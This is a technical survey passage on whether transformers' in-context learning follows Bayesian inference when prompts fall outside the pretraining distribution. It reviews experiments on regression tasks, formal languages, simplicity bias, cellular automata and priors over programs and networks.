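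Wang and colleagues trained one transformer on all three classes and tested it on four others, such as cubic functions. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three specialised transformers, which was always the one trained on neural networks. They also analysed a mixture of linear tasks in which each task has its own typical inputs. The ideal predictor gives more weight to tasks that fit the prompt's outputs well, much as in the earlier results on the closest wrong task, and to tasks whose typical inputs resemble the prompt's. A prompt's inputs can therefore shift the prediction towards a task that fits its outputs badly.

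An unfamiliar prompt may also require less generalization than it appears to. In another of their experiments, a transformer had to compute a linear function, round the result to a category and output that category's label. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, so it had to find the right one among the examples. After training on a wide enough range of labels, it handled labels it had never seen. When the underlying function became quadratic, a wider range of training labels did not help, even though the correct label was in the prompt.

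The same distinction appeared when they tested Llama-3-8B, a 2024 language model. It had to give each word one of ten labels, determined by a random linear function of the word's embedding, the vector that represents it in the network. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, but it did much better when it could copy the answer from an earlier example. A small transformer trained specifically on the classification task learned it well, so the examples contained enough information to solve it.

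### Tasks outside the trained region

Raventós and colleagues drew every new task from the distribution that had generated the pretraining list. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, drew test tasks from a wider distribution than pretraining tasks. Each task was a vector of ten coefficients with length 1, and so a point on a sphere. Pretraining tasks came only from a cap, the region within a given angle of one pole, and test tasks came from the whole sphere.

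Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well mainly on tasks inside the cap, although they began to generalize beyond it at around 45 degrees. Above 120 degrees, the error was about equally low everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs, this threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

An exact Bayesian predictor could not do this. Its estimate is an average of tasks in the cap, and no such average can lie beyond the plane that separates the cap from the rest of the sphere. For a cap of 120 degrees, that plane is half a unit from the opposite pole, so the squared error at the pole is at least 0.25. Goddard and colleagues use the nearest task in the cap as their Bayesian benchmark, which gives an error of 1 at the pole. Without noise, neither figure strictly comes from a Bayesian forecast, because no task in the cap fits all 50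 examples exactly. With noise, the forecast is well defined, and the transformers trained on large caps still generalised beyond them.

A 120-degree cap includes about 94% of all tasks on a sphere in ten dimensions, but only 75% in three dimensions. The transition stayed near 120 degrees in both cases, so the share of tasks covered does not seem to determine it. The transition also came at the same angle in transformers with two, three and ten layers. But the networks needed enough distinct tasks as well as a wide cap. In 480 further training runs, networks given only a few widely scattered tasks did poorly even on other tasks inside the cap.

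In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove when a simpler network generalises in this way. The network has a single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual step of turning attention scores into probabilities. Each task has 20 coefficients, but the pretraining tasks lie in two five-dimensional subspaces at right angles. The test tasks lie in a third subspace, at an angle θ to one of those two.

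As prompts grow longer, the trained network's error on these new tasks falls to the noise level for every θ. If there is no noise, 100 examples in both training and test prompts are enough to guarantee an error below 0.5. After pretraining on only one of the subspaces, the error instead approaches

5 sin²θ + σ²

Apart from the noise, this is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees.

This happens because the best single-layer network takes one step of gradient descent on the examples and keeps only the part of the result that lies in the span of the pretraining tasks. The two subspaces together span ten dimensions, which include every subspace between them. Because the network is so simple, its expected squared error depends on the pretraining tasks only through the averages of their squared coefficients and of the products of pairs of coefficients. A normal distribution that fills all ten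 dimensions can have the same averages as the two separate subspaces, so it leads to the same trained network, even though Bayes' rule gives different predictions under the two priors.

A six-layer transformer behaved in much the same way. Kwon and colleagues also trained a six-layer transformer on multiples of three fixed cosine waves, with only one wave in each prompt, and it accurately predicted sums of all three. This is better evidence that networks can combine functions than the line-and-wave experiments described earlier. The task is also easier than the one on which Yadlowsky and colleagues reported failures, because the waves are fixed and the network only has to estimate three coefficients.

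However, the theory takes the probability of tasks outside the pretraining subspaces to zero, whereas the regression experiments gave the coefficients a variance of 0.00001 in every direction. Every task was therefore possible in the experiments, and exact Bayesian inference could have identified any of them from 20 noiseless examples, even after pretraining on a single subspace. The transformer trained on one subspace still failed on tasks outside it, so it did not follow the Bayesian forecast even though that forecast was defined and correct.

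Pretraining tasks that span the space are not enough for every transformer to generalise. Even a small cap on Goddard and colleagues' sphere spans all ten dimensions, but training on one produced specialised networks. Azizian and Hasan (2026) argue in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that the shape of the prior matters too. Priors with heavier tails give more probability to extreme tasks. At a coefficient of 6, a standard normal distribution has a density of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, while a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a density of about 0.002. Their theory and experiments indicate that heavier tails make it easier to identify the right task when test tasks differ from pretraining tasks. However, networks then need more pretraining data to generalise well.

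### When the posterior collapses or does not exist

Huszár's research note asked what a transformer would do when no component of its pretraining mixture matched the prompt. Huszár also co-wrote a study of this question, *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025). In its small-scale experiments, transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component.

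They compare this to tempered Bayesian inference, which Grünwald and van Ommen recommended for misspecified regression. If the likelihood is raised to a power of 0.1, for example, evidence that would normally give odds of 1,000 to 1 gives odds of only 2 to 1. As with the tilted sine curves, departing from exact Bayes in this way may improve the forecast.

Ujváry and colleagues also report that transformers can generalise compositionally, combining rules they learned separately, even when the posterior is undefined. Tempering cannot explain this, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. They conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference based only on the training data accounts for the behaviour. A related workshop paper, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, reports the same kind of generalisation and suggests that transformers learn general algorithms as well as fitting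 the training mixture. Successful outputs alone do not establish this hypothesis about the mechanism.

### Reading a prior from a network's own samples

All these comparisons infer a network's prior from its predictions, which can be misleading. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two coefficients and a single observation, in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. A normal prior gives a posterior centred on 0.5 for each coefficient. A prior under which each coefficient is often zero puts much of the posterior near two solutions, with one coefficient close to 1 and the other close to 0. The average of those solutions is also 0.5 for each coefficient. If the next inputs are 1 and −1, the average predicted output is 0 under both priors, but the normal prior gives predictions around 0, while the other gives predictions near 1 or −1.

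Predictive Monte Carlo, the method used on coin tosses, estimates the task from the network's own continuations, so it doesn't rely on the average prediction. For regression, each continuation pairs random inputs with outputs sampled from the network's predictive distribution, and a least-squares fit to the completed sequence gives a set of coefficients.

A transformer pretrained on eight regression tasks had an implicit prior concentrated near those eight. After a prompt from one of them, its implicit posterior closely matched the exact posterior. With more pretraining tasks, the implicit posterior moved towards the posterior under the smooth prior, as the earlier comparisons of predictions would suggest. With 32 tasks, it approached that posterior early in pretraining and later moved back towards the exact posterior for those 32 tasks, which is the forgetting that Panwar and colleagues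 described.

The method can also detect changes that comparing predictions can miss. In a task where the network predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn, Aswadi and colleagues saw the implicit posterior shift towards the smooth prior after 16 draws, but did not see the shift when they compared predictions at the same prompt length.

The result most relevant to unsupported tasks is harder to interpret. When the network pretrained on eight regression tasks received a prompt from a new task, its implicit posterior matched neither the exact posterior nor the one from the smooth prior. The network may really differ from both, or the method may fail on such prompts. The method relies on the sampled examples eventually behaving like draws whose order does not matter, and nobody has shown that they do for this network. In the urn task, by contrast, the network's posterior on a new prompt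 matched the exact posterior for the list.

### Are these networks Bayesian under a smoother prior?

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the networks still follow Bayes' rule, but with a broader prior than the experimenter intended. Ridge regression is exact Bayesian inference under a normal prior. Raventós and colleagues also drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and above the threshold the transformers matched the best predictor for that distribution rather than ridge regression. They had therefore learned something about how the experimenter generated the tasks and were not applying the same smoothing to every list.

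This is a good description of networks well above the threshold. But calling a network Bayesian under some prior is not very informative until one specifies the prior. If the probability a network gives a sequence of examples does not depend on their order, then by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti some prior reproduces its forecasts exactly. Even a network that predicts very poorly could meet this condition. The reply is informative for ridge regression because the experimenters chose the normal prior before looking at the results, and it then predicted the network's answers on many different prompts.

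The same prior should explain a network's forecasts on both ordinary and unusual prompts. To check this with predictive Monte Carlo, one could estimate the prior from an empty prompt, update it by Bayes' rule on an unusual prompt, and compare the result with the network's implicit posterior. The network pretrained on eight regression tasks would appear to fail, since its implicit prior was close to the list of those tasks but its posterior on a new task was not the one the list implies. If the method proves valid on such prompts, this failure would be evidence against any fixed prior for that network, however smooth.

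A more elaborate version of the reply uses two predictors. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), a network's predictions are a mixture of those from a predictor that memorises the pretraining tasks and one that generalises from them. In the paper, a hierarchical Bayesian model of the two predictors' relative weights predicts the network's outputs throughout training. This version of the reply can accommodate intermediate lists and forgetting, which a single prior cannot.

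It still does not explain why training should favour the generalising predictor when the list is long. An ideal Bayesian that started out unsure whether tasks came from a fixed list or a normal distribution would see the same 32,768 tasks recur thousands of times and conclude that the next pretraining task was almost certainly on the list too. As training continued, its predictions would move closer to the exact Bayesian predictions for the list, whereas those of the transformers above the threshold moved away from them.

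For the transformers trained on a spherical cap, the broader prior cannot come from the process that generated the training tasks, because it never produced a task outside the cap. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would reproduce their results. A uniform prior over the sphere would not be enough, because transformers trained on caps of 45 degrees or more also handled coefficient vectors shorter than any in training.

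The prior a network appears to use depends not only on the pretraining distribution but also on the network and how it was trained. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, lowered the number of pretraining tasks at which transformers switched to ridge regression. Adding layers to a small transformer raised that number. Neither change alters the pretraining distribution.

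## Finding what decides the output when Bayes' rule does not

Factors such as weight decay and depth can influence the output even more on an unsupported prompt, for which Bayes' rule gives no prediction. Architecture may determine the output, so that transformers complete such prompts one way and recurrent networks another.

To test whether architecture decides the output, one can train several architectures on the same data, check that they reach about the same loss on held-out data, and compare their completions of prompts that the data could not contain. The next step is to keep the architecture fixed and vary only the random seed, the initial weights, the optimiser or the position encoding. Architecture decides the output only if networks with the same architecture still agree under all these changes.

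### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues made the first comparison on their six formal languages. Each language combines two rules, and each test prompt irreparably breaks one rule but can still be completed in a way that satisfies the other. They trained a transformer, an LSTM, an extended LSTM (xLSTM), a linear model, and Mamba, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The table gives the share of completions that satisfied the unbroken rule. It omits the linear model, which could not fit the languages. "Chance" is the score from giving every token the same probability.

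| Language | Unbroken rule | Chance | Transformer | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any string with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 45% | 86% | 68% | 59% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 7% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| a's, then equally many b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 66% | 38% | 44% | 30% |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets nested | 13% | 98% | 54% | 69% | 64% |
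| a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 19% | 7% | 12% | 10% |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nested or not | Brackets paired | 13% | 98% | 100% | 77% | 68% |

No architecture is best in every case. The third language gives the cleanest comparison, because all four networks completed its ordinary prompts perfectly and their test losses were close (0.022 for the transformer and 0.019 for the others). When completing the strange prompts, all four also kept any a's before any b's, but they differed in how often the total numbers of a's and b's matched.

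The figures overstate typical performance, since Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy each network reached at any point in training. Each figure is also an average over only five seeds. On the third language, the standard deviation in accuracy across seeds was 16 percentage points for the transformer, 21 for the LSTM and 25 for the xLSTM. The transformer's lead over the LSTM is about 2.4 standard errors. Its lead over the xLSTM is about 1.6 and could easily be luck. In the earlier experiment with this language, a five-layer transformer averaged 44%, so two transformers can differ almost as much as a transformer and an LSTM.

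The ranking also depends on the decoding method. These scores come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. When Mészáros and colleagues instead sampled each token from the network's predicted probabilities, the LSTM did best overall. The weights and predicted probabilities were the same, so a claim about which architecture "follows the rule" is incomplete without the decoding method.

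Part of the pattern held when Mészáros and colleagues tried two optimisers and three learning rates on the first five languages. With the best settings for each architecture, the LSTM stayed ahead on the two languages that require an even number of a's, and the transformer stayed ahead on the other three. Making the transformer larger did not help it with even numbers. They did not vary the position encoding, and their networks differed in size and in how much dropout (randomly disabling units during training) they used. The comparison is therefore between five complete set-ups and does not isolate the effect of attention or recurrence.

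### A failure that has little to do with strange prompts

The widest gap in the table, 7% against 100%, is the least informative about unsupported prompts, because the transformer had not learned the rule it would have needed to extend to them. On ordinary prompts from the same language, only 16% of its completions had an even number of a's.

Yet its test loss was 0.039, against 0.037 for the LSTM. A rough calculation shows how such a large failure can have such a small effect on the loss. Suppose a network learns everything about the language except that the number of a's must be even. It has to allow for the string ending after any a, while a correct network allows for this only after every second a. It therefore gives the actual ending about half the probability it should, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss for each string. Averaged over a string padded to about 256 tokens, that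 is 0.0027 nats per token, roughly the size of the observed gap.

A fair comparison thus requires more than matching test losses to within a few thousandths. The experimenter also has to check that every network follows the rules on ordinary prompts, as all four did on the third language.

### Sensitivity and simplicity

Deciding whether the number of a's is even is an instance of parity, which is hard for transformers for reasons that researchers partly understand. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own. Parity on three bits has a sensitivity of 3 at every input, the highest possible, while a majority vote on three bits averages 1.5.

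*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares networks with random weights. There are 2³² Boolean functions of five bits, so the chance that one picked uniformly at random is parity is below one in two billion. An LSTM with random weights computes parity more than 60,000 times as often. Random transformers mostly compute functions of low sensitivity, and this tendency is stronger in a 12-layer transformer than in a one-layer recurrent network.

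Training does not easily overcome the tendency. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be in a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights increase the loss a lot. In the paper's experiments, the minimum became steeper as inputs grew longer for parity but not for majority.

A preference for low sensitivity can also keep a network from learning the intended function. Suppose a label is "true" only when three random bits are all 1, but noise flips each bit 30% of the time before it reaches the network. Even when the network receives three 1s, the chance that the original bits were all 1 is only 0.7³, or about 0.34, so the best guess is always "false", a constant answer with zero sensitivity. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that for random functions of a few bits, the best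 predictor from noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the true function, and transformers trained on such inputs generally fail to learn the true function.

Low sensitivity is only one notion of simplicity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews others, including program length in RASP, a small programming language modelled on transformer operations. It describes the finding that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the data. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has serious drawbacks and proposes measuring how well the output withstands random noise in the input. These measures can rank the same two functions differently, so a claim that networks prefer simple functions should specify which measure it uses.

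Mészáros and colleagues offer more direct evidence, which they connect with their theory that an ideal predictor would favour simple rules. They followed a transformer as it learned the language of a's and b's. It first concentrated its probability on strings with all the a's before the b's, and only later on those that also had equal numbers of each. They interpret this as a preference for the simpler rule.

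A plainer explanation is that the ordering rule lowers the loss more, so gradient descent might learn it first even without a preference for simplicity. Of the 256 eight-letter strings of a's and b's, 70 have equal numbers of each, but only nine have all the a's first. Learning the ordering rule therefore excludes far more strings and lowers the loss by up to 4.8 bits, compared with 1.9 for the counting rule.

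### One architecture, several rules

If architecture determined the output, networks with the same architecture would agree. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every valid training string was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore label every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested. Like the classifiers trained on only two inputs, these networks are given no examples in a prompt, but their training data also don't determine how to label the test strings.

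All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On the test strings, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 classified test strings by their first symbol, although they did not use that method on the training data, where it would have failed. Li and colleagues suspect that the method is left over from early in training, when it was still useful.

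Depth made a large difference. Of the 66 perfect counters, 61 had one layer, five had three and none had two. Weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting but those with two layers towards nesting. The number of attention heads had no detectable effect. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, sometimes shifted a network's rejection rate on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

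Architecture still affected which rule a model learned. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none was a pure counter. LSTMs were much more likely to learn some rules than others, but the rule a transformer learned depended on its depth, weight decay and seed.

Transformers can differ in which functions they tend to learn, depending on details of their design. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites evidence that layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, can strongly affect whether a transformer learns sensitive functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* notes that the choice of activation function can also change the preference for simplicity.

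A network's starting weights can matter as much as its architecture. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers, LSTMs, convolutional networks and plain multilayer networks on learning a concept from ten examples. From random starting weights, accuracy after 200 updates ranged from 78% to 86%, depending on the architecture and the input format. The paper also used meta-learning, which tunes the starting weights on many tasks so that the network can learn a similar task quickly. From those weights, a single update gave 94% to 95% accuracy in every case.

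Some of that convergence may come from scores approaching the maximum, but it suggests that quite different architectures can acquire the same inductive bias. However, every architecture failed badly on tasks far from those used in meta-learning.

### How the training data change the answer

Changing the training data can alter how a network completes an unsupported prompt even when the new data contain no such prompt. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn English statements into questions. The training questions were consistent with two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary there. The rules give different questions for a sentence like "The dog that can swim will bark". The first produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and the second produces "Will the dog that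 can swim bark?" In training, no sentence of this kind appeared with an instruction to form a question.

The experimenters varied a separate part of the training data, in which the network only had to copy a statement. When no copied statement had a clause interrupting the main one, all 50 seeds failed to learn the main-clause rule. When every copied statement had such a clause, most seeds learned the rule. Every network was perfect on ordinary questions.

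Bayes' rule gives no forecast for the test prompts with either set of copied statements. The copied statements affected the output because the network uses the same weights for copying and forming questions, so what it learned about sentence structure in one task carried over to the other.

Mixed data made the outcome hard to predict. When one copied statement in ten lacked an interrupting clause, some of the runs that settled on a rule learned one that scored near 0% on the test sentences, and others learned one that scored near 100%. The number of sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five, networks memorised the structures instead of learning a general rule, and with at least 50 they reliably learned one. With numbers in between, accuracy on the test sentences fluctuated during training.

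Giving a model more information can make it generalize worse. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that solve subproblems recursively with models that write out a chain of reasoning. The chain-of-reasoning models have access to more of the problem, which can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the intended one. Given enough data, both kinds do well on familiar problems, but their performance differs outside the training domain.

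### Following a rule or matching examples

A transformer can also answer by resemblance, using attention to compare the current input with earlier ones and reuse their labels. The nearest-neighbour predictions on improbable step functions looked like a case of this. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) designed a test to tell whether a model answers by resemblance or by rule.

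Each item in their test has two features. Suppose red squares and red circles have the label "dax", blue circles have the label "wug", and the learner must label a blue square. Colour alone accounts for all the labels, so a learner that looks for a simple rule answers "wug". A learner that compares whole items finds the blue square equally similar to a red square and a blue circle, so it chooses each label half the time.

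Transformers always followed the rule when they had learned the labels during training, but split evenly between the two labels when the labelled items appeared only in the prompt. Their pretraining favoured neither answer, because the item to be labelled had always belonged to a class already shown in the prompt, and both methods work there. New combinations of features almost never came up, so the loss barely constrained how the models labelled them.

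This tendency depends at least partly on the training data. When Chan and colleagues pretrained a transformer on sequences that required the rule, it also followed the rule in new prompts. They also tested language models using shape and colour words and invented labels. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion behaved almost as if it only compared items. Enlarging the transformers trained on artificial data did not make them follow the rule more, although even the enlarged ones were small. Chan and colleagues suggest that rule-like generalisation helps predict natural language and that only large models learn it. They did not retrain the language models on different text, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

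*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers can readily handle unseen combinations of familiar basis functions, but only with particular kinds of training data. This may be one reason the earlier experiments on sums of functions disagreed.

### A rule withheld from training

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together, to test how far a network can go beyond resemblance to its training examples. In the main experiment, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. This is parity again, on eight possible three-cell patterns. Gray hid one pattern by excluding from the loss every cell where it occurred.

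Matching by similarity has to fail here. The three patterns that differ from the hidden one in a single cell have the opposite output, as does the pattern that differs in all three. The three patterns that differ in two cells have the same output. If the weights for patterns at distances 1, 2 and 3 are w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0, the net vote for the correct output is

3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

This can never be positive. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests, all of which get the hidden pattern wrong every time.

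A two-layer transformer was correct on at least 70% of the hidden cells in 47 of 60 long training runs, and the best runs reached 100%. The long runs covered six of the eight patterns, because Gray did not repeat the two that had partly succeeded in shorter training. Across all eight patterns, only 8 of 80 shorter runs succeeded.

The network did receive indirect evidence about the hidden pattern. It had to predict four time steps in a row, using its own output at each step as the input to the next. A wrong value at a hidden cell therefore led to errors in nearby cells one step later, and those cells did count towards the loss. Gray found that one time step places no constraint on the hidden values, but two give about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns on average, enough to determine all of them.

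A network that fills in the hidden pattern wrongly therefore has a higher training loss, whereas the continuation of "abaa" does not affect the loss. The result refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but it is not evidence that they follow the right rule when the loss does not determine the rule.

Another of Gray's experiments points the other way. It used an automaton with five-cell neighbourhoods and hid eight of the 32 patterns. With prediction over several steps, average accuracy on the hidden patterns was 97%. With a single step, which removes the indirect evidence, it fell to 63%, about the accuracy expected from the overall balance of outputs.

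Gray also tested chains of two operations on whole numbers, leaving out one of the 49 possible pairs of operations at a time. The transformer had to identify both operations and write out its working. It averaged 42% on the missing pairs, compared with 4% for the best baseline. Each operation still appeared in training as part of other pairs, so this tests whether the transformer can recombine familiar operations, which the proof about similarity does not cover. When the transformer had to name the operations without writing the intermediate results, its accuracy on one pair dropped from 73% to 29%.

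### Predicting completions in advance

An inductive bias is a useful explanation only if it predicts the completion in advance. "Transformers prefer simple rules" does not predict how a model will complete "abaa", because adding b's until the numbers of a's and b's match is simple, but so is stopping immediately. The linear model stopped immediately on every prompt in this language, and so scored 100% on the ordering rule. People do not agree on a natural answer either. In a pilot study by Mészáros and colleagues, 14 participants saw three strings from the language and were asked to complete others that broke the ordering rule. They made the numbers equal only 42% of the time.

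A definite measure of simplicity can give better predictions. In Gray's three-cell automaton, the correct rule has an average sensitivity of 3. Changing the output for the hidden pattern lowers it to 2.25, so a preference for low sensitivity predicts that the network will get that pattern wrong. Matching by similarity predicts the same error. Early in training, the transformers' accuracy on the hidden pattern was in fact near zero. It stayed there until they were right on about 85% of the visible cells, then rose sharply in the successful runs. The bias therefore predicts what the network does before the indirect evidence takes effect, although this test cannot show whether the bias is toward low sensitivity or similarity.

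*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) makes a riskier prediction, that transformers effectively cannot learn a function that returns the first bit of the input, even though its average sensitivity is only 1 and most people would call it simple. The paper proves that, given long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights will have some input at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The first-bit function has no such input, because flipping the first bit always changes the output. The theorem concerns sufficiently long inputs, so the 18 networks that judged parentheses by the first symbol, on strings of at most 40 symbols, do not necessarily contradict it.

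Predicting how an individual network will behave may require inspecting it. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among their 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. The search found no such head in about a third of the networks that rejected most of the test strings. Its results still helped predict a network's behavior when depth and other training settings were already known.

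Such a head is not necessarily what makes the network follow the rule. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned attention with a uniform average, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, but networks with another type followed it more often.

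## Widening the prior to cover the prompt

Attention heads and sensitivity scores can help predict a completion, but they do not make the prediction Bayesian. A Bayesian forecast for "abaa" requires adding something that the pretraining distribution lacks, such as a prior over all computable rules or over all possible networks. By the mixing argument, any added distribution that can produce the prompt yields a forecast, however small its share. A forecast is therefore easy to get, but it is harder to justify the addition and to show that trained models behave as it predicts.

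### A prior over every computable rule

The Solomonoff mixture, which came up earlier as a predictor that some prompt can steer towards any computable target, is about as broad as a prior can be. It gives a positive weight α(q) to every distribution q that a computer program can approximate from below, and adds up their probabilities for a sequence x:

S(x) = Σ α(q) q(x), summing over all such q

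A common choice of weight is 2^(−K(q)), where K(q), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes q. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the mixture favours simple explanations but excludes none.

If a distribution μ in the mixture generates the sequence, the mixture's forecasts converge to μ's. The sum includes a term for μ, so S(x) is at least α(μ) μ(x). Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of S exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, the excess over a million tokens averages at most 0.001 bits per token. Other positive weights would change the 1,000-bit bound, but it would still not grow with the sequence, so the choice of weights has a negligible effect on average loss once the sequence is long enough.

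S gives every finite string, and so every prompt, a positive probability. But as Mészáros and colleagues point out, S takes only one sequence, so one would have to attach the prompt to the end of all the pretraining documents. The convergence result also covers only sequences that μ can produce. If μ produces only grammatical strings, the result does not apply to the letter after "abaa".

Mészáros and colleagues therefore separate training from prompting, and explain their approach with a story. Bob has a language model that generates the training strings. Charlie alters one string so that Bob's model could never have generated it, and Alice has to predict how the model will continue it. Her task has a definite answer because the model defines a prediction for every context, including those it would never generate. She assumes that the model completes altered strings by the same procedure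 as ordinary ones.

Alice needs a prior over complete lists of forecasts, with one forecast for each possible context. If q now stands for such a list and D for the training data, her prediction of the next token y after context c is

R(y | c, D) = Σ α(q | D) q(y | c), where α(q | D) is proportional to α(q) q(D)

Multiplying the forecasts in a list gives a probability for every string, but different lists can give the same probabilities. In an example from Mészáros and colleagues, a string has two binary digits and the first is always 1. Two lists differ only in their forecast for what follows a first digit of 0, which is 0 in one list and 1 in the other.

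No training string starts with 0, so both lists give any dataset the same probability. The factor q(D) cancels, and the odds between the lists stay at their prior value however much training data there is. If the shortest programs for the two lists take 20 and 23 bits, the odds remain 8 to 1. If we ignore all other lists, the forecast for a second 0 is then 8/9. In a different programming language, the lengths might be 23 and 20 bits, and the forecast would be 1/9. Changing the language can therefore change the forecast permanently, whereas in ordinary Solomonoff prediction it adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss.

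A preference for short programs doesn't settle the forecast for "abaa" either. Consider two programs for the language in which a run of a's precedes an equal run of b's. One checks whether the text contains a b and, if so, writes b's until the numbers match. The other checks only whether the last letter is a b. The two programs agree on every grammatical context, because only b's can follow a b. After "abaa", the first must write b, while the second acts as if the opening run of a's were continuing and may write another a. Which program is shorter depends on how the programming language handles searching and indexing.

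The training data rule out lists that fit badly, and which of the rest is preferred depends on the analyst's choice of programming language. Nobody can compute R exactly, and Mészáros and colleagues offer it as a guide to how an ideal predictor should behave. They conjecture that networks trained to approximate it would be better at following one rule after a prompt has broken another.

### A prior over networks

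Replacing programs with neural networks gives a prior closer to what developers train. Let p(w) be the probability of drawing the weights w at random before training. Bayes' rule multiplies p(w) by the probability that a network with those weights gives the training data. The forecast for a prompt is the average output of all the networks, weighted by this product. For a very small problem, one could approximate the forecast by drawing many sets of random weights, keeping the networks that fit the data, and counting how many of them complete the prompt in each way.

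Training follows a gradient instead of drawing weights at random, but it might still reach each solution about as often as this procedure would. Mészáros and colleagues cite two papers associated with this idea, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2019) and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard and colleagues, 2020). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks.

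Several results from the previous section fit this view, including the low sensitivity of transformers with random weights and trained transformers' difficulty with parity. Weight decay can also be interpreted this way, since penalising the squared size of the weights is equivalent to giving them a normal prior centred on zero.

The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it. With 32,768 pretraining tasks, their transformers moved towards ridge regression, although a predictor that used the list of tasks would have saved roughly 5 nats per sequence. Even the shortest runs contained about 128 million sequences, for a total saving of around 640 million nats. The list has 262,144 coefficients. Even if storing each one lowered the log prior probability by 10 nats, storing them all would lower it by only 2.6 million. Exact inference over networks should therefore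 have favoured networks that stored the list, unless the architecture could not store or use it. The calculation is rough, but the two figures differ by a factor of more than 200.

Even if training did sample networks in proportion to their posterior probability, the forecast would be an average over many networks, and a user interacts with only one. On ungrammatical prompts, the 20 networks of Reizinger and colleagues balanced the letters between 34% and 63% of the time. Under the sampling view, that spread can reflect uncertainty about which network training will produce, but the view does not predict which of the 20 a user will get.

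A more basic objection is that a prior over networks moves the inference to the training run, whereas the original account explains in-context learning as updating a posterior over latent tasks as examples arrive in the prompt. Once training ends, the prompt is only an input to a fixed function, and a network that ignored every example in it could still be a good sample from the posterior. Alice's prediction has the same feature, because the weights α(q | D) do not depend on the prompt. Both approaches may explain where a completion comes from, but neither implies that the model uses the prompt as evidence.

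### Giving an unfamiliar instruction a finite score

Tong and colleagues keep the inference in the prompt and extend only one of the inference's factors. Their prompts contain an instruction, some examples and a final input. They call an instruction unsupported for a task if pretraining never paired the two, even if the words are common. For instance, "please revert" can mean "please reply" in Indian English, but a model trained on a lot of code may have seen "revert" used only to mean undoing a change.

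Let t be a rival task and t* the one the user intends. The log odds of the rival are the sum of three parts:

log odds of t = prior and input terms + r(i) − evidence from the examples

For a rival task t and the intended task t*, the instruction score r(i) is log [p(i | t) / p(i | t*)]. It is infinite if pretraining paired the instruction with the rival but never with the intended task. Tong and colleagues assume that the average log-likelihood ratio between tasks is finite, so the rival must also be able to produce the examples. Bayes' rule then gives a definite forecast that permanently rules out the intended task, although they treat the forecast for such prompts as undetermined by pretraining. The forecast is undefined only if no task in the prior ever produces the instruction. Their extension therefore sometimes supplies a missing forecast and sometimes replaces one that p already determines.

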